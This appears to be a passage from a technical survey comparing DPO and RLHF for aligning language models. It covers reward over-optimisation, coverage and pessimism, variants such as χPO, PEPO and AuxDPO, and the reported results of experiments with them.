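Some developers use DPO first and then continue with online training against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy that has stayed close to its reference is a less safe starting point for this online training than one that has moved further away. The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at three values of β. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems to raise its average score from three small reward models, which were also fitted to UltraFeedback. They measured true performance by counting correct final answers.

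They divided the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. A positive gap means that the score has grown proportionally more than the accuracy. They measured damage as the sum of the positive gaps over the whole run, which was 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1 and 145.8 for β = 2.38.

They propose that a large β concentrates the policy on a narrow range of answers, to which the reward models give differing scores, and that online training quickly exploits these differences. The scores did differ more at larger β, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 at the largest value and 1.80 at the smallest.

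The rest of the explanation fits the evidence poorly. The three policies had almost the same entropy before online training, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the policy tied most tightly to the reference model gained entropy during training. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other two policies' answers were. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that entropy rises with β, but the researchers cite it to support the opposite claim.

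The measure of damage is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the researchers' definition means that accuracy had grown more than the reward-model score. At the smallest β it fell as low as −3 million, but the measure excludes all negative values. Even by chance, three results would fall in increasing order one time in six.

A more basic problem is that Sahoo and colleagues reused each policy's β to set the strength of the KL penalty in online training, so the runs differed in both stages. The increase in damage may come entirely from the online penalty, not from DPO. Separating the two effects would require varying β in DPO while keeping the online penalty fixed.

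## Is a KL penalty enough to prevent over-optimisation?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model. But whether a move is safe depends on how much information the data contain about the answers the policy moves towards, which KL divergence measures poorly. Several groups have therefore changed the DPO loss to better account for this information.

### Coverage and pessimism

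In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If it generated both answers in each of 1,000 preference pairs, A would appear about 1,000 times and C about 200 times. An answer with a reference probability of one in 1,000 would appear about twice, so any estimate of its reward would be little better than a guess.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well such data cover a policy π with the coefficient

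C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over answers that the policy itself writes. The coefficient is 1 for the reference, 2 for a policy that always answers A, 10 for one that always answers C, and 1,000 for one that always gives the rare answer. Higher values mean worse coverage.

The coefficient C(π) also limits how much errors in the learned reward can grow. Suppose the learned reward difference between two of the reference model's answers has a root-mean-square error of ε. The average error in the reward difference between one of the policy's answers and one of the reference model's is then at most ε · √C(π). A coefficient of 10 can roughly triple the error, and a coefficient of 1,000 can multiply it by about 32.

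Pessimism means discounting the estimated rewards of answers that the data covers poorly. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1, give or take 0.1, and answer C has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 1.5. A method that maximises the estimate chooses C. A pessimistic method compares the low ends, 0.9 and 0.5, and chooses A. It will sometimes miss a good answer, but it is less likely to choose a bad one whose reward was overestimated.

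Without pessimism, a method may need data that cover every policy it could choose, because it can end up favouring a single overrated answer. A pessimistic method needs data that cover only the policy it is meant to match. Huang and colleagues treat this weaker requirement as the theoretical mark of robustness to over-optimisation.

### Why the KL penalty is weak

The coverage coefficient averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer with a probability of one in 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 and the coefficient is 1,000. If the reference probability is one in a million, the divergence only doubles to 13.8, while the coefficient rises to a million.

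If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which increases with the coverage coefficient. This limits the factor to about 1 + R/β, or 11 in this example, up to constant factors.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to the one-in-1,000 answer and 0 to everything else. With β = 0.1, the KL optimum gives that answer a probability of 96%, compared with 0.9% under both penalties. A larger β would also keep the answer's probability low under KL alone, but it would weaken the policy's response to well-supported rewards too.

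### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even a tiny KL divergence may give no protection if rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if true quality is light-tailed but the errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence close to zero, yet their true quality is no better than the reference model's.

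Suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of producing an answer with a reward above t. Answers with rewards above one million then have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003. If the chance fell exponentially, as e^(−t), raising the probability of those answers to one in 100,000 would require a divergence of about 10.

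We could detect this policy from its coverage coefficient, which is about 10⁸ because the extreme answers have become 10¹³ times as probable. A chi-squared penalty on the policy would therefore be very large.

Current reward models do not seem to have such tails. The researchers scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search every possible sequence, and one test on random tokens gave an ambiguous result.

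Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not explain the over-optimisation Gao and colleagues measured, so the researchers suggest that errors depend on quality, perhaps because answers with large errors also have features that people dislike. Heavy tails are therefore more a danger for future reward sources than an explanation of the declines measured so far. A bounded reward avoids the problem, although it can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter, as in share trading. The theorem also does not show that training would find the bad policies.

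### χPO: a one-line change to DPO

To apply their penalty without a reward model, Huang and colleagues repeat DPO's derivation. Let z be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. With both penalties, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β · (z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, as it does in DPO. The resulting method, χPO, has the loss

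−log σ(clip[β · (z_w + log z_w) − β · (z_l + log z_l)]),

where the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. The logarithm has to stay because the optimum under the chi-squared penalty alone can give some answers zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails.

The new term matters most when an answer becomes more likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected answer keeps its reference probability. To reach a margin of 1, the chosen answer must rise to 22,000 times its reference probability in DPO but only 8.8 times in χPO, so the loss's effect on the pair weakens much sooner in χPO. If both answers lose probability, both values of z approach zero and the loss is almost the same as DPO's, so the new term does not directly stop chosen answers from losing probability.

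The guarantee for χPO has four main conditions. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, and the reference must have written the answers in the data. The policy must be able to represent the optimum under both penalties. Finally, the implicit rewards of any two answers to a prompt must not differ by more than a fixed bound. With high probability, the trained policy's average reward then falls short of any comparison policy π′ by at most, ignoring constants,

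ε · √C(π′) + β · C(π′) + ε²/β.

The second term is the shortfall due to too much caution, and the third is the shortfall due to over-optimisation. If ε = 0.1 and C(π′) = 4, then β = 0.05 makes each term 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Multiplying or dividing β by ten raises the total to 2.22. With the best β, four times as much data halves the shortfall. But the best β depends on the comparison policy's coverage, which developers do not know, so the guarantee they get is looser.

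Much of the protection comes from the condition on implicit rewards, which rules out policies that greatly favour an unrated answer. The clip cannot enforce this condition for unrated answers, because the loss includes only rated ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the condition is mild because the optimal policy under their two penalties meets it, whereas DPO's optimal policy can require differences in probability far too large to meet an equivalent limit.

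The argument that tuning β cannot stop DPO from over-optimising uses an example with two prompts and n preference pairs. Each prompt has four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer half the probability, two rare answers 1/(2n) each, and a poor answer the rest. On the first prompt, the safe answer has a reward of 0.5, one rare answer has a reward of 1, and the other two answers have 0. On the second, the safe answer has a small positive reward and the others have 0. The learner knows all this except which rare answer has the reward of 1. About 37% of the time, no pair for the first prompt contains either rare answer, so the data don't show which one is better and training may favour the wrong one.

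The table shows the safe answer's resulting probability at the optimum when n = 1,000 and its reward on the second prompt is 0.05.

| β | DPO, first prompt | DPO, second prompt | χPO, first prompt | χPO, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 94% | 58% | 86% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 73% | 99% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

DPO needs a large β to resist the overrated answer on the first prompt, but a small one to learn the slight preference on the second. χPO can do both with β = 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that with n pairs, DPO's shortfall on such problems shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Halving DPO's bound requires squaring the number of pairs. The example also reproduces the drop in chosen answers' probability. With β = 0.05, the safe answer falls from 50% to 4% on the first prompt, although it wins its comparisons with the poor answer.

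Huang and colleagues then trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts with each method, running every setting three times. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

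At DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates poor settings much better, although it also got worse over four passes with β = 0.05. The same β restrains the policy more in χPO, so comparing the methods at equal β does not hold regularisation equal. But χPO's best result was about as good as DPO's, so its greater robustness did not reduce quality.

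### The dispute over adding an imitation loss

A simpler remedy is to make the policy imitate the chosen answers while it learns from the comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularised preference optimisation, or RPO. For each pair the loss is

DPO loss − ηβ · log π(y_w | x),

where η sets the strength of the imitation. Unlike the reference and β, the imitation term changes the direction of a pair's update.

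Developers had already used such terms, including the one in ORPO. Liu and colleagues derive theirs from a form of pessimism. They look for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model:

maximise over π the minimum over r of η · {E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + L(r).

Here y is sampled from the policy, y′ comes from a baseline such as the chosen answers, and L(r) is the usual reward-model loss on the labels. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the labels but gives the policy's answers low scores. If the data contain little information about an answer, the adversary can lower its score without raising L(r) much, so a policy that relies on such answers does badly.

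Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the quality of any policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√N for N pairs. To get a practical loss, they reverse the order and choose the reward function before the policy. The best policy for a given reward is again π*. Writing the reward in terms of that policy cancels Z(x) and leaves the DPO loss plus the imitation term.

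Huang and colleagues object to the reversal. The reversal is valid if, for any two reward functions the model can represent, the model can also represent one that, under every policy, is at least as good for the adversary as their average. Linear reward models meet this condition because the average of two linear functions is linear, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not.

The first prompt in the χPO example shows why it matters whether the policy or the reward function is chosen first. A simplified version omits the KL term, the baseline and the label loss, and allows only two reward functions, each favouring a different rare answer. If the policy is chosen first, giving the safe answer guarantees a reward of 0.5. If the reward function is chosen first, the policy can give the rare answer with a reward of 1. If the adversary could use the average of the two functions, each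 rare answer would have a reward of only 0.5, and the order would not matter.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with an imitation loss fails on their example at every β and every strength of imitation. The safe and poor answers each have the same probability under both candidate policies, which differ only on the rare answers. Imitating answers in the data therefore cannot help the learner choose between the two policies.

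This refutes the guarantee for arbitrary sets of policies, but the imitation loss may still help language models. A language model can represent far more than two policies, so the loss can move probability back to the chosen answers. When Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, chosen answers kept a notably higher log-probability with the imitation loss than without it.

The improvement in answers was smaller. GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's in 56% of comparisons for the model based on Mistral and 54% for the one based on Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so neither is clearly different from 50%. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores rose from 21.2 to 23.3 for the Mistral model but only from 15.4 to 15.5 for the Gemma model. Both models also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten.

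### Reweighting the answers in the data

The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's answers, whereas DPO's restraint averages over answers in the data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, correct for the difference by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by

w = [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

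Importance sampling uses such weights to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. An answer that the policy produces three times as often as the reference should count three times as much. In the earlier worked pair, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 2, so the pair's weight is e¹⁻² = e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

With these weights, the squared term that restrains DPO near the start of training has the same gradient as the KL divergence, even after the policy has moved away from the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a problem with four answers and found that the weights kept the two gradients closely aligned throughout. Without the weights, the gradients pointed in similar directions when β was large but could oppose each other when β was small.

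The proof assumes that the reference model generated the data and that the policy and the reference can produce exactly the same set of answers. The weight for a whole answer is a product of per-token ratios and can become very large, so the researchers cap it, which stabilises training but makes the estimate inexact. A finite dataset also omits most of the answers a policy might produce, and reweighting the data cannot make up for those missing answers.

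Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the method works partly by stopping training. The average ratio fell during their runs, which means the rated answers were losing probability. This reduced the weights of the pairs until they had little effect. In DPO, by contrast, a pair's weight depends only on its margin.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and trained it to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate reward model as the standard of quality. With β = 0.01, DPO and DPO with an imitation loss peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The reweighted method and χPO avoided this decline. They also compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback, after one pass through the data with β = 0.05. The dialogue figures are win rates against the chosen answers.

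| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with imitation loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Reweighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Reweighting improved the dialogue results by about 3 points, but the differences on AlpacaEval are too small to be conclusive. At this ordinary setting, χPO and the imitation loss did worse than plain DPO when GPT-4 judged the dialogues. Their benefits seem greatest when β is very small or training is long.

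### Pessimism when the source of the data is unknown

The answers in UltraFeedback come from many models, including GPT-4, rather than from the reference model. χPO and the reweighted method use the reference model's probabilities to estimate how well the data cover an answer, so their guarantees do not hold on such data. In February 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposed a method called PEPO, which assesses an answer by whether several separately trained policies agree on it.

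PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then scores each answer by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the scores to sum to 1. Suppose one policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Ignoring the correction, the lowest values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, which rescale to 67%, 22% and 11%. Averaging the two policies would give C 32.5%.

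Rejection sampling avoids the need to rescale the scores of all possible answers, which is impossible in practice. The system draws an answer from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the answer's lowest score divided by the probability that policy gives it. If the system draws from the first policy in the example, it always keeps A and B but keeps C only one time in twelve. It then needs 2.2 draws on average to keep one answer, and it needs more when the policies disagree more.

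The amount of data PEPO needs provably depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not every possible policy. Developers do not need to know who wrote the answers or how good the coverage is. But the proof applies only to tabular policies, which give every answer to every prompt its own adjustable probability. The bound on the data needed also grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible answers, and a language model has too many possible answers for the bound to be useful.

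The experiments also depart from the theory. For a problem with one prompt and 20 answers, the theorem requires 32 policies for 95% confidence, but three worked best in the researchers' test of that size. Each extra policy leaves less data for the others. In their main language model experiments, the researchers combined the policies token by token, which is faster than rejection sampling but only approximates the method in the proof.

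Even so, PEPO did well in these experiments. The researchers trained several models on UltraFeedback and compared their AlpacaEval 2.0 answers with those of the starting models. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once it used enough policies. At each method's best point, the win rates were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation loss |
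|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the lead may come from combining several policies rather than from pessimism.

A smaller test isolates the effect of not knowing where the data came from. The best of three answers made up 93% of the data. When the reference had the same probabilities as the data, PEPO and χPO both beat DPO. The researchers then used a reference that put 99.95% of its probability on a worse answer. χPO treated the best answer as poorly covered, despite its share of the data, and chose a worse one. PEPO still found the best answer because its policies agreed on it.

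PEPO's main practical drawback is that it does not produce a single trained model. Its policies share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights, so they need little extra memory, but generating an answer takes longer than with DPO. The result also cannot serve as the starting point for further training. The researchers leave open whether any DPO-like method can offer a comparable guarantee for general policies, such as language models, when the source of the data is unknown.

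## When should DPO and RLHF produce the same model?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from RLHF's objective, so in theory the two methods have the same optimum. Both should reach the best policy for people's true preferences if four conditions hold. People's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data must cover every answer the reference model could give, the policy must be able to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, DPO and RLHF can still produce the same policy, but one that serves people badly. If one of the other conditions fails, they can produce different policies.

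### Preferences that do not follow Bradley–Terry

RLHF and DPO both fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood to the same labels. RLHF adjusts a reward model to do this, and DPO adjusts the policy. If each can represent any reward, they find the same best fit whatever the labels are, though that fit may not describe anyone's preferences.

Raheja and Pochhi describe two ways this happens. First, preferences can run in a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons. People might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. As with the circular labels discussed earlier, a balanced circle leaves the policy equal to the reference under both methods. Some researchers handle circular preferences by doing without a reward and looking for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's. Second, labellers can belong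 to groups with opposite tastes. If half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the pooled labels split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared. Identifying such groups takes rankings of at least three answers, because pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that RLHF's optimal policy must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. This fails when the reference favours the other answer so strongly that the reward difference can't make up for it, as in the earlier worked pair when β = 1 and 75% of people prefer the chosen answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods then pursue different objectives, because DPO only pushes the policy to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the other, than the reference does.

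But DPO and RLHF have the same optimum here too, with the rejected answer about 18 times as likely as the chosen one. The proposed condition instead identifies pairs on which both methods, even with perfect training, would leave the policy favouring the less popular answer. Yang and colleagues add constraints to RLHF's objective to rule out such policies, which changes the goal of training rather than restoring an equivalence.

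### Answers that the data do not cover

Even when the labels follow Bradley–Terry, the data may contain little information about answers that the reference rarely generates. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares how much coverage DPO and RLHF need when the reference generated the answers in the data. It measures coverage by C, the largest factor by which a policy raises any answer's probability above the reference's.

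Global coverage requires a single finite bound, C, that holds for every possible policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on one answer, the reference must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. An answer with a log-probability of −40, like the chosen one in the worked pair, requires C to be above 10¹⁷. Partial coverage is less demanding because the bound has to hold only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference.

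Song and colleagues use an example with three answers to show why partial coverage is not enough for DPO. Suppose the first two answers are equally good, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 and the third a probability of 0. After training, the implicit rewards for the first two answers are both too low, but by only 0.01. With β = 0.1, this error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The difference between the first two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. Yet the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because the policy now gives some probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference.

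A real language model gives every answer some probability, so its divergence would be finite. If the reference gave the third answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the divergence would be about 4. The example also shows only that such a policy exists. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether DPO training would reach it.

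RLHF avoids this problem if the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of RLHF's optimal policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β, which is 20 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The data then need to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could make RLHF fail in the same way, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound. Song and colleagues add that, because KL divergence only weakly constrains the probabilities of individual answers, partial coverage may hold only with a very large C.

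### Measuring KL on the policy's own answers

Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method that adds RLHF's penalty to the DPO loss:

DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It also samples new answers from the policy and uses their log-ratios to estimate the divergence. This requires no labels for the new answers and no reward model. HyPO is unrelated to the earlier method of the same name, which clips the reference's gap.

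On Reddit summaries, the hybrid raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. With Pythia 1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the divergence fell from 45 to 27. Over three runs, the win rates had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.5 points. The larger model also drifted less from the reference with the hybrid than with DPO when trained for five passes through the data.

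The gain was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after the hybrid. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid barely changed it (8.09). The researchers trained only the last four layers, which limits how much either method could change the model. On summaries, the hybrid still won less often than PPO had in earlier work, so a missing KL penalty may not be DPO's only disadvantage.

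### Policies that cannot express the true reward

The derivation of DPO lets the policy take any distribution. A language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible answers, so its log-ratio rewards make up only a small part of all possible rewards. Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified when the true reward lies outside that part. They prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO finds the policy that minimises

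Σ n(y, y′) · KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference), summed over all pairs of answers,

where n(y, y′) is the number of times labellers compared the pair. If the policy can express the true reward, it can predict every preference correctly, and the counts make no difference. If it cannot, some predictions must be wrong, and the counts determine which errors matter most.

Their example has three answers, here called D, E and F, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns D, E and F probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so raising D's probability relative to F's always lowers E's.

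Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. With β = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1 to match their reward difference. This changes the probabilities of D, E and F to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.85. With an accurate reward model, RLHF sets θ to about −1, which changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25 and raises the average reward to 1.42. RLHF could not have lowered the average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty. If most comparisons had been between D and E, DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction.

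The labels in this example are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry, the optimisation is exact, and C is only 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage does not guarantee DPO's success. Song and colleagues proved that it does when the implicit rewards are also accurate on average, but this one-parameter policy cannot meet that condition.

Shared parameters can also help DPO reach the same model as RLHF. In an example from Song and colleagues, a policy scores three answers using two features, and the second answer's features lie halfway between those of the other two. Suppose the policy starts uniform, labellers compare only the first two answers, and the second has a reward 1 higher. With β = 1, fitting this difference also raises the third answer's score by 1 relative to the second. The probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both rated answers have become less likely, but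 this is the correct optimum if the third answer's reward really is 1 higher than the second's.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. If δ_w and δ_l are these numbers for the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(margin + δ_w − δ_l) + a penalty.

The penalty restricts the extra numbers to combinations that would not change RLHF's best policy, at least when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of D and E is one such combination, because changing θ can raise one only by lowering the other. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are then the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which θ can represent, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the extra numbers supply. The policy therefore learns to favour E, no matter how often labellers compared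 each pair.

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. The researchers compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive but not with RLHF, so these results do not show that AuxDPO reaches RLHF's solution. Developers also commonly set β to 0.1 or less, where the large-β theory may be inaccurate.

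### Which model is too limited?

The reward model can also be too limited to express people's preferences. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact training. They scored policies on RLHF's penalised objective using the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
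|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO and RLHF perform equally well when the policy and the reward model are both too limited but can express exactly the same rewards. In that case, an online version of DPO, which collects new preference pairs on the policy's answers during training, can outperform both. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO cannot always match RLHF.

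Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward was exact, and worse when the policy was full and the reward model was limited. These results matched the predictions, although the models were small and the limits artificial.

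For models of equal size, they expect the policy to be weaker than the reward model more often than the reverse. A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to the value of everything that could follow, and that value depends on the reference model as well as the reward.

### Why a second stage can help without new information

The remaining condition is that training reaches the optimum, and one method may need more data than the other to do so. Training online against a reward model often gives better results than DPO, even though both start from the same human judgements. A reward model fitted to preference pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and the answers generated by the policy add no human judgements.

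*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this. It first proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, even with poor coverage, if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and the policy can represent the optimum. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, because a reward model with bounded scores can't express the same set of rewards as DPO's policy.

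They then made ordinary DPO and online training as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned model and using the same preference data. Both used the DPO loss with the same settings. For online training, the policy wrote 25 answers to each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. Online training still gave better summaries, according to GPT-4o. When it started from the fine-tuned model, its win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's across different amounts of preference data. Online training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without using new human labels.

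Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** DPO may restrain the policy too weakly, as Song and colleagues argue. But online and offline training used the same regulariser here, and adding a KL penalty to DPO had not closed the whole gap in earlier work.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. When the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, the win rate hardly changed.
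- **More varied data.** Reward models might benefit more from answers written by many different models. The researchers replaced the data with answers from the fine-tuned model alone, labelled by GPT-4o, and online training still improved on DPO.
- **Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers.** Separate reward models were better at picking the best of many new answers. But they also predicted held-out labels from the original data more accurately, so unfamiliar answers cannot be the whole explanation.

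In the last of these tests, removing the reference from the implicit reward improved its accuracy, but the implicit reward was still less accurate than a separate reward model.

Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. If simple functions take less data to learn, the reward model can learn from relatively few pairs. RLHF's second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

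If their explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. They tested this on two-word summaries, which need little planning, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To judge by this measure, a model has to know the human summary, in which case it can simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

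These tests support the prediction but do not isolate the cause. Shortening the answers removes other difficulties besides planning. Implicit rewards also rely heavily on exact wording, which ROUGE-L rewards, so the result fits Razin and colleagues' explanation of why implicit reward models rank worse.

### Evidence for and against the explanation

Shi and colleagues give theoretical support for the idea that a simple reward takes less data to learn. They construct a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this, so its error shrinks like k · log(d)/n for n pairs. DPO's error shrinks only like d/n, because the best first token depends on what may follow, which brings in the other features. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

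That advantage requires searching for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, but the error they can guarantee for it is no smaller than DPO's once n is large enough for their lower bound on DPO's error to apply. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separate reward models did outperform implicit ones as the data became scarcer.

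Part of the explanation conflicts with Razin and colleagues' earlier finding that implicit reward models can learn to recognise Hamiltonian cycles without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues also prove that the reliance on wording can be enough to cause a gap. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model ranks tokens missing from the training data no better than chance, however long it trains. An ordinary reward model can rank them correctly if its representations capture what the tokens mean. This is another reason a separate reward model might help, but they studied how well models rank answers, not whether online training produces better ones.

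*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses online DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons of its own answers, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences and a simple class of policies. If each batch is large enough, every update makes the policy's answers cover the target better, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative. This can explain why collecting new preferences during training helps. It does not directly explain Swamy and colleagues' results, because their new labels came from a reward model trained on the old data.

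## Which works better in practice, DPO or RLHF?

The first comparisons favoured DPO. In later comparisons with better-tuned PPO, RLHF usually beat DPO trained on a fixed set of answers. Most of that lead disappears when DPO trains on new answers generated by the policy.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. The researchers varied how strongly each method held the model to the reference model, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 training steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so the result cannot be explained by errors in a learned reward model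 and shows that PPO optimised the shared objective less well.

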